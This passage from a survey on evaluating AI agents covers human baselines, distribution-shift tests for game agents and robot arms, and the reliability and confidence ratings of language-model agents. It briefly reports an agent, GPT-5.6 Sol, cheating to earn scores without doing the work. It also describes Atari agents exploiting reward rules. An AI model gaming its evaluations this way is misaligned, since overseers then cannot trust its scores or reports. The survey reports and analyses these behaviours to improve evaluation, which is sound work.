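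More human measurements would help with the long tasks, but they are expensive. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes instead to predict human times from AI models' results, using a difficulty scale derived from those results and calibrated on tasks with known human times. This could extend the method to more benchmarks without a new human study for each one. But the predictions depend on the link between difficulty for AI and human time, which Nguyen and Fithian found to be weak for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. The link has to be assumed for tasks longer than any that people have been timed on.

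### Time limits and RE-Bench

An agent and a person may improve at different rates as they work. Suppose that an agent reaches 50 points in its first hour and then stops improving, while an expert gains 10 points every hour. After two hours the agent leads by 50 to 20, but after eight hours the expert leads by 80 to 50. An evaluator who reported only one of these results would mislead readers.

RE-Bench, which Wijk and colleagues published in 2024, contains seven research problems in machine learning, such as writing a fast program for a graphics processor and turning GPT-2 into a useful chatbot. People had eight hours to get the highest score they could on each problem. When METR includes these tasks in its time horizon, an agent succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. The result depends on that working time, because the same agent might beat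 people who stopped after two hours and lose to people who had a week.

People working on RE-Bench could use AI assistants, which Kwa and colleagues say may have raised their scores. The baseline therefore represents engineers with access to the AI tools of the time rather than unaided human skill. That is a sensible standard for an employer who would let staff use such tools.

Longer Atari games let the agent Rainbow beat more human records without making it much better at most games. Toromanoff and colleagues compared its scores with the world records and found that it beat none when each game stopped after five minutes, one when it stopped after 30 minutes, and three with no limit. People had set the records over several hours of play, so some were out of reach in a short game. In a few easy games the agent never lost a life, and its score grew with the time allowed. Its median score rose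 only from 2.35% of the record at five minutes to 2.83% without a limit.

Extra hours do not always help an agent, as Kirgis and colleagues found with one of their research agents. Time is also hard to match fairly, because an agent usually works faster than a person and can do more in the same number of hours. An equal budget might favour either side, depending on wages and the price of computing. A good comparison reports scores at several time limits, along with the cost of each.

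### Equal scores and different decisions

An agent can match people's scores without making decisions the way they do. KataGo beats the best human Go players but loses to a trick that amateurs can learn. Toromanoff and colleagues found other strange habits in their Atari agents. In *Bowling*, an agent learned to avoid knocking down all the pins at once. Its training counted every reward as at most one point, so it earned more by knocking them down one at a time. In *Bank Heist*, an agent kept collecting the same bonus. These habits led to poor scores, but a respectable average could hide similar habits in a game that happened to reward them.

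One reply is that an agent's method doesn't matter if its results are good. A delivery company wants parcels to arrive on time and has no reason to insist that its planning software work the way a dispatcher does. This argument is sound when the score includes everything the company cares about and the test resembles the agent's real work.

Comparing human and machine scores is difficult because people draw wider conclusions from a human's score. An engineer who can repair a complex program can almost certainly repair a simple one, so an employer can learn a lot from a short test. The same inference is riskier for an agent whose strengths and weaknesses do not follow the human pattern. GPT-5 consistently fails some tasks and just as consistently succeeds at others of similar length, so its average score may reveal little about how it will do on the next task.

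It can also be useful for a person and an agent to make different mistakes. Suppose a physician and an agent are each right in 90% of cases. If they make the same mistakes, both are wrong in 10% of cases. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in only 1%, and exactly one is right in another 18%. Working as a team, they could then be right more often than either alone, if they could tell who was right when they disagreed. Their equal scores don't show how often they could do so.

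For this reason, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should put more effort into testing people and AI together. They cite a study in which human–AI teams assessed systematic reviews (surveys of research evidence) with 89% to 96% accuracy, better than people or AI alone. But they also cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that a more accurate AI can make a team less effective if people cannot predict when it will be wrong. In the NOHARM study, the obstacle was that physicians often left GPT-5.4's good suggestions out of their plans.

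Kulveit and colleagues still recommend testing AI alone for quick screening, and they accept that a self-driving system must pass such tests. Tests with real participants are slower and more expensive, so they would reserve those mainly for systems close to release. The right comparison depends on how people will use the agent. If a program advises physicians, evaluators need to compare physicians with and without it, but if it acts alone, they need to compare it with the people it would replace.

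### When the agent surpasses every available judge

Once every new agent beats the best specialists by a wide margin, a human baseline can no longer distinguish a good agent from a better one. Atari researchers could raise the baseline from beginners' scores to world records, but if an agent beat all the records, there would be no higher human standard to use.

People can still judge some work that they could not have done themselves. A programmer can run a program they could not have written, and anyone who knows the rules of chess can see who won a game. Consistency checks also work without a stronger player, and they have exposed errors by Leela Chess Zero. But automatic scoring is reliable only while the agent cannot manipulate it, and GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating shows that a capable agent may find ways to earn a score without doing the work.

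Where developers have no useful human baseline, McCaslin and colleagues ask them to explain why and to offer another reference point. One option is for a panel of independent specialists to decide in advance what scores would be worrying. The specialists must understand what someone could do with a model that reached a given score, but they don't have to outperform the model themselves. Their thresholds are expert opinions, not measurements of human performance.

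Another option is to compare the agent with other AI models. This is inexpensive and can continue indefinitely, but McCaslin and colleagues warn of a ratchet effect. If each model looks only slightly more capable than the last, a long series of reassuring comparisons can hide a large total increase in capability. METR relied partly on this kind of comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol. It had no robust estimate of the model's time horizon, so it used other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems.

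## Changing the environment on purpose: games, simulators and robots

A score measures how well an agent does under the conditions of the test. A robot that picks up a can as reliably as a person may still miss it after somebody moves the camera. Evaluators can look for such weaknesses before an agent goes into use by deliberately changing its environment and measuring the effect on its performance. They don't need to know the best policy to do this, but they need some reason to believe that a good agent could cope with the change.

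### What can change

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a single step of an agent's work. The environment is in a state $s$, the agent receives an observation $o$ and takes an action $a$, the environment moves to a new state $s'$, and the agent receives a reward $r$. The probability of the whole step is a product of five factors:

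$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\,p(o \mid s)\,p(a \mid s,o)\,p(s' \mid s,a)\,p(r \mid s,a,s').$$

A distribution shift changes at least one of them. For a warehouse robot, the five might change as follows:

- **Starting state:** the boxes begin the day in unfamiliar places.
- **Observation:** someone knocks the camera, so the same scene produces a different image.
- **Execution of the policy:** a cheaper chip rounds the numbers in the robot's neural network, so the same learned policy picks different actions.
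- **Dynamics:** the floor is wet, and the same command moves the robot further.
- **Reward:** the company decides that late deliveries matter more than it had thought.

Random motor errors count as a change in dynamics, because the policy still chooses the same action and only the result differs. A robot can see something new at every step without any change in its environment, for example when obstacles move by a fixed rule. In that case, the environment changes only if the rule does.

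*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a set of tests for simulated robot arms, separates static shifts, which the evaluator fixes before a run, from runtime shifts, which happen during it. A bowl might start in an unusual place, or it might move while the arm is reaching for it. Only runtime shifts test whether the robot can adjust an action already under way.

### Measuring the loss

The simplest measure is retained performance, which is performance under the changed conditions divided by performance under the original ones. One number can hide a lot, so it helps to plot performance against the size of the shift. Suppose that two agents attempt the same tasks in increasingly thick fog:

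| | No fog | Light | Medium | Thick | Average | Retained in thick fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95 | 90 | 80 | 65 | 82.5 | 68% |
| Agent B | 95 | 95 | 95 | 45 | 82.5 | 47% |

The averages are equal, but A gets worse gradually while B fails suddenly. An operator could notice A's decline before it became serious, but would have no warning with B because its score stays at 95 until it collapses. A's worst case, meaning its lowest score in any tested condition, is also better than B's.

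B may still be the better choice. The average in the table gives every kind of weather the same weight, but some kinds are more common than others. If half of all days are clear, 30% have light fog, 15% medium fog and 5% thick fog, A averages 89.75 and B averages 92.5. The worst case matters more when a failure would do serious harm, or when an opponent can choose the conditions, as the program trained to beat KataGo did.

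The percentage of its normal score that an agent keeps under changed conditions can also make a weak agent look good. Wibowo and colleagues compiled results for several policies for driving a simulated car from camera images. In the hardest weather, a policy called DrQ kept about 60% of its normal score and one called SRM kept about 49%. But SRM scored 45 points in that weather, compared with 23 for DrQ, which had driven poorly even in good weather. The normal scores are estimates from published graphs. Evaluators should therefore report the scores alongside the percentages.

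### Recovery and the shift adaptation score

Some agents keep learning after a change, so evaluators also want to know how long they take to recover. Recovery time is the time from the change until performance returns to a chosen target. Wibowo and colleagues combine recovery time with other measures in a shift adaptation score (SAS), which ranges from 0 to 1.

All performance must first be on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $Z_{\text{pre}}$ and $Z_{\text{post}}$ be the average performance in a period before the shift and in a period of length $H$ after it. Let $Z_{\text{end}}$ be the performance at the end of the later period, $\Delta_{\text{rec}}$ the rise from its lowest point to its end, and $T_{\text{rec}}$ the recovery time. If the agent needs to recover but never reaches the target, $T_{\text{rec}}$ equals $H$. Then

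$$Z_{\text{final}} = Z_{\text{post}} + \frac{1 - Z_{\text{post}}}{2 - Z_{\text{post}}}\,(Z_{\text{pre}} - Z_{\text{post}}),$$

$$\text{SAS} = \frac{\sqrt{Z_{\text{final}}\, Z_{\text{end}}}}{1 + \dfrac{T_{\text{rec}}}{H}\,(1 - \Delta_{\text{rec}})(1 - Z_{\text{end}})}.$$

Good performance over the whole period and at its end raises the numerator, while slow recovery raises the denominator and so lowers the score. Suppose an agent's success rate averages 0.9 before the shift and 0.6 after it, falls as low as 0.3, and ends at 0.8 without reaching a target of 0.9. Then $Z_{\text{final}}$ is about 0.69, the numerator is 0.74, the denominator is 1.1, and the score is 0.67.

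The formula can give a higher score to an agent whose performance dropped further. If the same agent had fallen to 0.1 instead of 0.3, with the same average and final values, its score would rise to 0.70, because the formula counts the climb from a lower point as a larger recovery. For a robot working near people, the largest drop in performance may matter most. A higher success rate before the shift also raises the score, so if two agents do equally well afterwards, the one that lost more can score higher. These cases support Wibowo and colleagues' recommendation to report the separate measures alongside the score.

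They tried the score on a simple task in which an agent crosses a 30-by-30 grid to a target while avoiding ten obstacles. Three standard learning algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO) trained for 250 episodes. The researchers then changed one component and let training continue for another 150. The table gives the average score over five runs:

| Component | Change after episode 250 | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
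| Starting state | Agent starts on the right instead of at the bottom | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Observation | Agent's view shifts by one cell in both directions | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Execution of the policy | Software rounds the network's outputs | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
| Dynamics | Obstacles move one cell per step | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| Reward | Target and obstacles count for less, each move costs more | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |

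No algorithm scored highest in every test. DQN had the highest score when the obstacles began to move and the lowest when the agent's starting place changed. Results varied widely between runs, and several of the gaps between algorithms are small by comparison, so the table is better evidence for the large differences than for the exact ranking.

Some of the scores also reflect how much each algorithm had learned before the change. Just before it, DQN succeeded in 96% of episodes, but PPO in only 73%. The recovery target was 90% for both, so PPO could return to its old level and still count as unrecovered. When the software began to round its outputs, PPO's success rate rose to 81% because PPO was still learning. The researchers therefore also trained each algorithm without any change. All 15 combinations in the table had lower average success than these runs, which is better evidence of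 harm than comparing success rates before and after the change.

The study's measure of immediate damage is less useful. It compares the success rate just before the change with the rate one episode later, but each rate is an average over the previous 50 episodes. A single episode can move that average by at most 0.02, so the measured drop would have been small even if the agent had failed completely after the change.

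### A brittle agent or a harder task

When performance drops, the agent may have relied on something that no longer holds, or the task may have become harder for everyone. Regret makes the difference precise. Let $J$ stand for expected return in the original environment and $J'$ for expected return in the changed one, and let $J^*$ and $J'^*$ be the best achievable returns in each. Then an agent's loss splits into two parts:

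$$J(\pi) - J'(\pi) = \underbrace{\big(J^* - J'^*\big)}_{\text{harder task}} + \underbrace{\big(\text{regret}'(\pi) - \text{regret}(\pi)\big)}_{\text{worse decisions}}.$$

Nobody can compute either part without the optimal policies, but if a reference policy outscores the agent on the changed task, the gap between their scores is a lower limit on the agent's regret there. The reference can be a group of people or an agent trained on the changed task from the start.

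Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, used both. They changed Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory, which let them repaint objects, freeze enemies or swap a maze. They trained agents with PPO on the original games and tested them on the changed ones, then trained other agents directly on the changed games. At least three people per game practised on the original and played both versions. The table shows the average scores for five of the changes:

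| Game and change | Agent, original game | Same agent, changed game | Agent trained on changed game | People, original game | People, changed game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeway*: all cars the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man*: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| *Pong*: opponent stands still after hitting the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
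| *Boxing*: player can use only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| *Kangaroo*: no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the agent scored four-fifths less in the new maze than in the old one. An agent trained in the new maze scored almost as much as the original agent had in the old maze, and people did equally well or better in the new one, so it was not much harder. The original agent had apparently learned a route rather than how to navigate.

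The last two rows show why one reference may not be enough. In *Boxing*, people playing with one arm scored slightly below random play (−12.8 against −10.8), which suggests that the game had become much harder, but a retrained agent scored 82.2. In *Kangaroo*, the retrained agent scored zero, which suggests that the game was impossible, but people scored 12,200. A high score from any reference proves that good performance is possible, but a low score proves very little because another reference might succeed.

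*Pong* needs a different calculation. Scores there can be negative, so dividing −12.6 by 16.0 gives a meaningless result. The evaluator can instead measure both scores from the level of random play, as the human-normalised score does. Random play scores −20.1 in the changed game. If it scores about the same in the original, the agent retained

$$\frac{-12.6 + 20.1}{16.0 + 20.1} \approx 21\%.$$

The human scores in this study are rough because each game had only about three players. In a follow-up, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested at least eight people on each of 15 games (the paper gives the total number of people as 128 in one place and 134 in another). Participants practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original game for 15 minutes and a changed version for another 15. Most of the changes were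 meant to make the game easier, for example by stopping the traffic in a game about crossing a road.

People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in *Bank Heist* and clearly in *Ms. Pac-Man*, perhaps because the players were tired or had settled on a safe route through the first maze. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learned from the screen image, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. Some agents received a list of objects and their positions instead of an image. One such type, which used a decision tree to choose actions, lost less than 30% in nine games. Misreading the screen therefore explains part of the problem, but even the agents given object lists did badly after many changes to the rules.

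Blüml and colleagues picked changes that had hurt most agents and that they expected people to handle, so the study does not show how often agents fail when a game gets easier. The comparison also favors people, who always played the changed version last, after more practice, and could keep learning for its full 15 minutes, whereas the agents got no further training during the test. This could explain some of the human gains, but not why agents did so much worse once the cars had stopped.

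### Skilful play toward the wrong goal

An agent can score lower in a changed environment without being less skilled. In the platform game CoinRun, the agent must reach a coin. The coin is normally at the end of the level, so an agent that has learned to run to the end earns the same reward as one that has learned to look for coins. Delfosse and colleagues describe how Langosco and colleagues (2022) showed that agents had learned to run to the end. When the coin is somewhere else, such an agent can get past the obstacles as well as before and still miss the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

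CoinRun's levels already varied in background and layout, but the coin was always at the end. More levels of the same kind would not have shown whether the agent had learned to reach the coin or just the end of the level, but a single level with the coin in the middle could have. When evaluators choose a change, they should therefore ask which two explanations of the agent's success it would separate.

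*Pong* is a similar case. The computer opponent normally moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so an agent can play well by watching the opponent's paddle. Delfosse and colleagues report that agents did this and therefore missed the ball once the opponent stood still. A map of the parts of the image that influence a decision, a common tool for explaining neural networks, did not reveal the problem because it highlighted the ball and both paddles. An observer would have assumed that the agent was following the ball.

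The agents' failure in *Kangaroo* has a different cause. According to the game's manual, the mother kangaroo should rescue her joey, but the agents learned to punch monkeys, which earned about 4.5 times as many points. When the researchers removed the monkeys, the agents lost their main source of points. The agents had learned what earned points, so the fault lay in the reward. More varied training could help in CoinRun, but in *Kangaroo* the designers would have to change the points or accept that the agent will pursue a different goal from the one they intended.

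A single success rate doesn't show whether an agent failed because it pursued the wrong goal or because it lacked skill. In CoinRun, an evaluator could separately record how often the agent gets through the level and how often it reaches the coin. An agent that falls into a pit needs more practice, but more practice on the same levels could make an agent that runs past the coin pursue the wrong goal faster.

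### Robot arms under 42 kinds of change

Robot arms now perform very well on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports that some of these systems made the same grasping movement after the can was removed, reached for its usual place after it was moved, and followed nearly the same path when the instruction was replaced with a string of meaningless symbols. These were individual examples and do not prove that the robots had memorised movements.

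For a systematic test, the researchers defined 22 static and 20 runtime shifts and applied them to eight tasks. The shifts covered the position and appearance of objects, the camera, the robot's starting pose, delays, and the wording of instructions. Reviewers watched more than 82 hours of simulated attempts to check that the changed tasks still made sense and were physically possible. The study tested 17 policies, and the table gives the success rates of five:

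| Policy | Normal conditions | Static shifts | Runtime shifts | Retained under runtime shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% | 83% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% | 72% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% | 67% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% | 79% |
| π0 | 63.8% | 38.6% | 35.3% | 55% |

Runtime shifts lowered the 17 policies' scores by an average of 26.5 percentage points, and every policy lost at least 16.7. Scores under normal conditions did not reliably predict which policies would handle the shifts best. FastWAM scored 4.5 points higher than π0.5 under normal conditions but lower under both kinds of shift.

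Which policy looks more robust also depends on the measure. Under runtime shifts, π0's success rate fell by 28.4 percentage points and OpenVLA-OFT's by 32.5, which makes π0 look more robust, but π0 had fewer points to lose because it started at 64%. OpenVLA-OFT looks more robust when the loss is measured relative to the starting rate, because it retained 67% of its original success rate, compared with 55% for π0.

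As with the Atari games, the drops alone don't show whether the tasks had become harder, but comparing policies can help. One static shift, which affected how the robot carries out its actions, left 15 of the 17 policies with a success rate of 5% or less. LingBot-VA still succeeded in 86.7% of attempts and X-VLA in 71.7%, so the other policies had failed at tasks that were still possible.

Another reference is how well the robot does after retraining. The researchers gave π0.5 extra training on changed versions of eight other tasks, with ten demonstrations for each task. Its success rate when an obstacle blocked the path rose from 19.8% to 96.3%, which shows that the obstacle had not made the tasks much harder. When the camera was changed, its success rate rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%. The robot may need far more training, or some of the camera positions may hide things it must see.

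Combined shifts are harder to interpret. Five policies each coped with two static shifts when each shift occurred alone. Cosmos Policy, for example, succeeded 87.5% of the time under one and 99.2% under the other. If the two shifts had caused failures independently, it should have succeeded about 87% of the time when they occurred together, but it succeeded 12.9% of the time. The other four policies scored between 9.2% and 12.5%. All five scores are close to one in eight, which is what a robot would score if it always solved one of the eight tasks and none of the others. The policies may share a weakness, or the combination may have made most of the tasks nearly impossible. Having a person operate the simulated arm by remote control could help show which.

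A simulator can set up the same scene for every policy. With a real robot, a person usually puts the objects back by hand and may have to decide whether a clumsy attempt counts as a success. Someone who knows which policy is running could place an object more conveniently or judge a doubtful attempt more leniently. Blinding can prevent this, as it did when Yu and colleagues evaluated MYCIN's prescriptions. A computer can choose the policy for each attempt at random and hide its name until all attempts are scored.

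Attempts on real robots are also slow, so samples tend to be small. If two policies each have a success rate of about 70% and each gets 50 attempts, chance alone will typically shift the measured gap between them by about 9 percentage points. A trial of that size could confirm the largest differences in the table but not most of the smaller ones.

### Fallbacks

A good fallback, such as stopping or asking for help, can make an agent look worse if the evaluator counts only successes. Suppose a household robot attempts 100 tasks in poor light. It completes 70, fails harmlessly at 10 and breaks something in 20. Its designers then add a fallback that stops it in 30 of these tasks, including 17 where it would have broken something and 13 it would have completed. The robot now completes 57 tasks and breaks something in 3. An evaluator should therefore report how often the agent acts, how well it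 does when it acts, and what is lost when it uses the fallback.

A fallback needs a way to detect trouble and a better action to take. Haiyang Zhao (2026), in *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, studied both in simulated walking and running machines that learned to move using camera images. One test made the walker's torso three or five times as heavy. A detector compared recent images with those from normal conditions. With false alarms in 5% of normal cases, it caught more than 95% of cases at every weight tested, including weights not used to set it up.

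Detecting that something had changed was not enough to correct the walker's movement. The controller scored only about 26 points with the heavier torsos, compared with 935 in a test that changed only the friction. Zhao trained small extra networks to correct its actions for each known weight. The gain of 5 to 8 points was statistically reliable, but the walker still scored only in the low thirties. Retraining the main controller directly worsened its performance under normal conditions.

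The system also had a reject option. When the images looked more like normal conditions than like a heavy torso, it applied no correction and left the original controller in charge. Zhao tested this on changes for which no correction existed:

| Change | Correction active, without reject option | Correction active, with reject option | Change in score, without | Change in score, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
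| Different friction | 100% | 1.1% | −23.2 | −8.1 |
| Stiffer joints (double damping) | 100% | 0.4% | −18.0 | −2.7 |
| Weaker motors (lower gear ratio) | 100% | 54.3% | −2.8 | −0.3 |
| Torso twice as heavy | 100% | 70.2% | −3.8 | −4.2 |

The reject option reduced the harm from unsuitable corrections in three of the four cases, though it may not account for all of the reduction because the two evaluations may have used different versions of the controller. The reject option worked best for changes in friction and damping because the original controller already handled those well. With a very heavy torso, the original controller fails, so handing control back to it would not help. Stopping is not always safe either, since a walker that freezes in mid-stride will probably fall.

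Robot arms are better placed because most can stop safely. In an experiment with five policies, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* imposed a pause after each runtime shift. Success rates rose by 18.9 to 28.1 percentage points for four of them, perhaps because some disturbances pass on their own, but fell by 15.7 points for OpenVLA-OFT. Replaying movements recorded from an undisturbed run lowered every policy's average success rate, by 16.8 to 40.8 points. The policies did not choose when to pause, so the gains show what a robot could achieve if it recognised the disturbance itself.

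Detectors can raise false alarms and miss real changes. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a robot that makes 20 independent checks during a task has a $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, chance of at least one false alarm. Checks made moments apart are not independent, so the true figure would be lower. As an example of a missed change, Wibowo and colleagues describe an agent that used to start on the left 70% of the time and now starts there 30% of the time, but a fault has also mirrored its camera, so it still sees "left" 70% of the time. The change can't be detected from those first images, although the agent's movements will soon look wrong.

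### How far the results carry over

The main objection to all these tests is that an agent's success under one change is a poor guide to its success under another, and there is good evidence for this. In results that Wibowo and colleagues compiled for a simulated robot hand, a method called PIE-G lost about 30% of its normal success after large changes in colour but 81% after a large change of camera view. Another method, SGQN, lost about 64% after the colour changes and 43% after the camera change. Which method looks more robust therefore depends on which change is tested.

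The same change can have different effects depending on whether it happens before or during a run. The robot policy LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of attempts when the container that should receive an object was in a new place from the start, but in only 29.2% when the container moved during the run. Camera changes lowered success more when made before the run, with 6.3% of attempts succeeding, compared with 60.8% when the camera changed during the run.

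Kinds of change are also hard to rank by severity in general, because their sizes have no common scale. In one experiment with a simulated running machine, random noise in the observations reduced the score by 84%, while noise with the same standard deviation in the actions reduced it by 34%. The same amount of noise may disturb one much more than the other, so this result does not show that the machine is more sensitive to bad sensors than to bad motors.

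A policy's average success over many shifts is a better guide to how it will do under other shifts than a single result is. The four policies with the highest average success under *LIBERO-Pro2.0*'s static shifts (MolmoAct2, Cosmos Policy, LingBot-VA and π0.5) also had the four highest averages under its runtime shifts, though in a different order. Both averages come from the same eight tasks in the same simulator, so this is weaker evidence than results from a new setting would be. Still, it suggests that some policies are more robust in general, and that a broad set of tests can identify them.

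Evaluators can't test every combination of changes. The 42 shifts form 861 possible pairs, and the results for combined shifts show that two shifts together can have quite different effects from either one alone. Evaluators have to choose what to test, and the best basis for choosing is how people will use the agent. For a warehouse robot, they should test wet floors and dirty cameras more than a change in gravity. Evaluators who call an agent robust should state which components they tested, how large each change was and whether it came before or during the run.

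As with consistency checks, evaluators learn more from failures than from successes. From the *Pong* agents' losses, an evaluator can predict that the agents will struggle whenever the paddle's position no longer matches the ball's. But developers can train on any published test, and Blüml and colleagues expect this to happen with their own games if the games become popular. Evaluators therefore need to keep some changes secret, as Wu and colleagues did with most of their medical cases.

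## Changing the environment on purpose: language-model agents

A language-model agent works mostly by reading and writing text. It receives an instruction, calls tools (programs that search the web or change a database, for example), reads what they return and decides what to do next. An evaluator can therefore change the agent's environment by rewording the instruction, altering the format of the data or making a tool fail. But these agents can also act differently when nothing has changed, so an evaluator needs to know how much results vary under the same conditions before attributing a failure to a change.

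Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured both. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that may require browsing the web, reading files or running code. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline. It talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings under the airline's rules, and it succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state.

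The researchers ran each task five times under identical conditions. They also ran the tasks with three kinds of change:

- **Tool faults:** each call to a tool had a 20% chance of triggering a fault, such as a timeout or a server error.
- **Altered formats:** a departure time might change from 14:00 to 2:00 PM, or a field called `flight_number` might become `flightNumber`.
- **Reworded instructions:** GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations.

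### Five attempts at the same task

If an agent succeeds in a share $p$ of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

$$(2p - 1)^2,$$

and its score on a benchmark is the average over all the tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a result that is either success or failure, which is $p(1-p)$ and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives $1 - 4p(1-p)$, which equals $(2p-1)^2$. (The 2026 conference version of the paper corrects a mistake in how an earlier preprint calculated this measure.)

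| Chance of success per attempt | Outcome consistency | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.64 | 99.999% | 59% |
| 50% | 0 | 97% | 3% |
| 10% | 0.64 | 41% | 0.001% |

An agent that nearly always fails gets the same consistency score as one that nearly always succeeds, so the score means little without the success rate. But it can distinguish between agents with the same success rate. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of attempts. The first always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the others, so its consistency is 1. The second has a 60% chance of solving each task, so its consistency is 0.04. An airline could learn which requests the first agent cannot handle and send them to a person. That would not work with the second agent, because it is equally likely to fail on any request, and it would succeed in all of five attempts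 on only about 8% of tasks.

The relevant column of the table depends on how the agent is used. A programmer who can test five versions of a program and keep the one that works needs the agent to succeed only once, while an airline that acts on the agent's first answer needs it to succeed every time.

Five attempts also make an agent look steadier than it is, because even a coin will sometimes land on the same side four or five times. With $K$ attempts, the expected score is

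$$(2p-1)^2 + \frac{4p(1-p)}{K}.$$

An agent with a 50% chance on every task would therefore average 0.2 in this study, although its true consistency is zero.

Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all 15 models, meaning that agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to take similar kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. These results may overstate how consistent agents are in practice, because the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words wherever the model allowed it. Developers often leave that randomness on because it can improve accuracy.

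### Faults, formats and wording

For each kind of change, the study's robustness score is the retained performance, capped at 1:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy with the change}}{\text{accuracy without it}},\; 1\right).$$

The cap introduces a small bias that can make a harmless change look damaging. If accuracy moves by chance from 60% to 66% on one benchmark and from 60% to 54% on another, the ratios are 1.1 and 0.9, which average 1. The cap lowers the 1.1 to 1, so the average falls to 0.95.

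Most models scored close to 1 for tool faults and altered formats. Rewording had less predictable effects. Most of the leading models handled it well on τ-bench, but several lost much of their accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline's tools limit the effect of rewording, because they allow few sequences of actions and an agent that misreads a request often takes the same actions anyway. On the open web, a slightly different reading of a question can start an entirely different search.

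It seems odd that agents should cope with broken tools and stumble over casual English, but the faults were milder than they sound. According to the study's pseudocode, the software made up to three attempts to recover from each fault before it passed an error to the agent, and these worked with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent would then see an error in only

$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 2.1\%$$

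of its calls. An agent that made 20 calls would have about a 35% chance of meeting even one. (The text describes the agent itself as doing the retrying, which would be a harder test.) About 90% of the faults were also timeouts, server errors, rate limits or network errors, all of which tell the agent plainly that something went wrong.

The rewordings may not match the originals perfectly either. One GAIA-style example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version asks, "whats the population of paris according to recent census data", so the agent no longer has to work out that the city is Paris. Rewordings like this would make informal language seem less harmful than it is.

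The study's overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability (how well an agent judges its own success). Over two years of new models, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. The gap may be partly due to the fault and format tests, which together make up two-ninths of the score. Most models were already near the maximum on both tests, but that cannot explain their low consistency.

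Rabanser and colleagues argue against counting on agents to become reliable simply as they improve. They accept that an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent, but say that current agents are far from perfect and that developers keep moving to harder tasks. They also accept that consistency is sometimes unwelcome, for example in a program meant to suggest new ideas.

### Knowing when to stop or ask

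An agent that fails 10% of its tasks would be much safer if it could tell which ones it had failed. To test whether agents can do this, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after every task, then measured two properties of the ratings.

Calibration is the match between an agent's confidence and its success rate. An agent that gives many tasks a confidence rating of 80% should succeed in 80% of them. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate. Discrimination is the ability to rate successes above failures. Its score is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

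Suppose that two agents each attempt ten tasks and succeed in seven:

| | Confidence in the 7 successes | Confidence in the 3 failures | Calibration | Discrimination | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70% | 70% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| Agent B | 60% | 40% | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.84 |

Agent A's average confidence matches its overall success rate, but its ratings don't show which tasks to check. Agent B's ratings are less accurate about its overall success rate, yet a person who checked every task rated below 50% would find all three failures. The combined score is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. It differs by only 0.05 between these two agents and is the only measure of predictability in the overall reliability score, so an operator who wants to know when to step in should look at discrimination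 separately.

Calibration improved in newer models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, although all the agents remained badly overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved somewhat on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. For most models on τ-bench, setting aside the tasks with the lowest confidence worked no better than choosing tasks to set aside at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

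Because the agents gave their ratings after finishing, the ratings can show which work a person should check, but not whether an agent would have stopped in time, for example before paying a refund it had doubts about.

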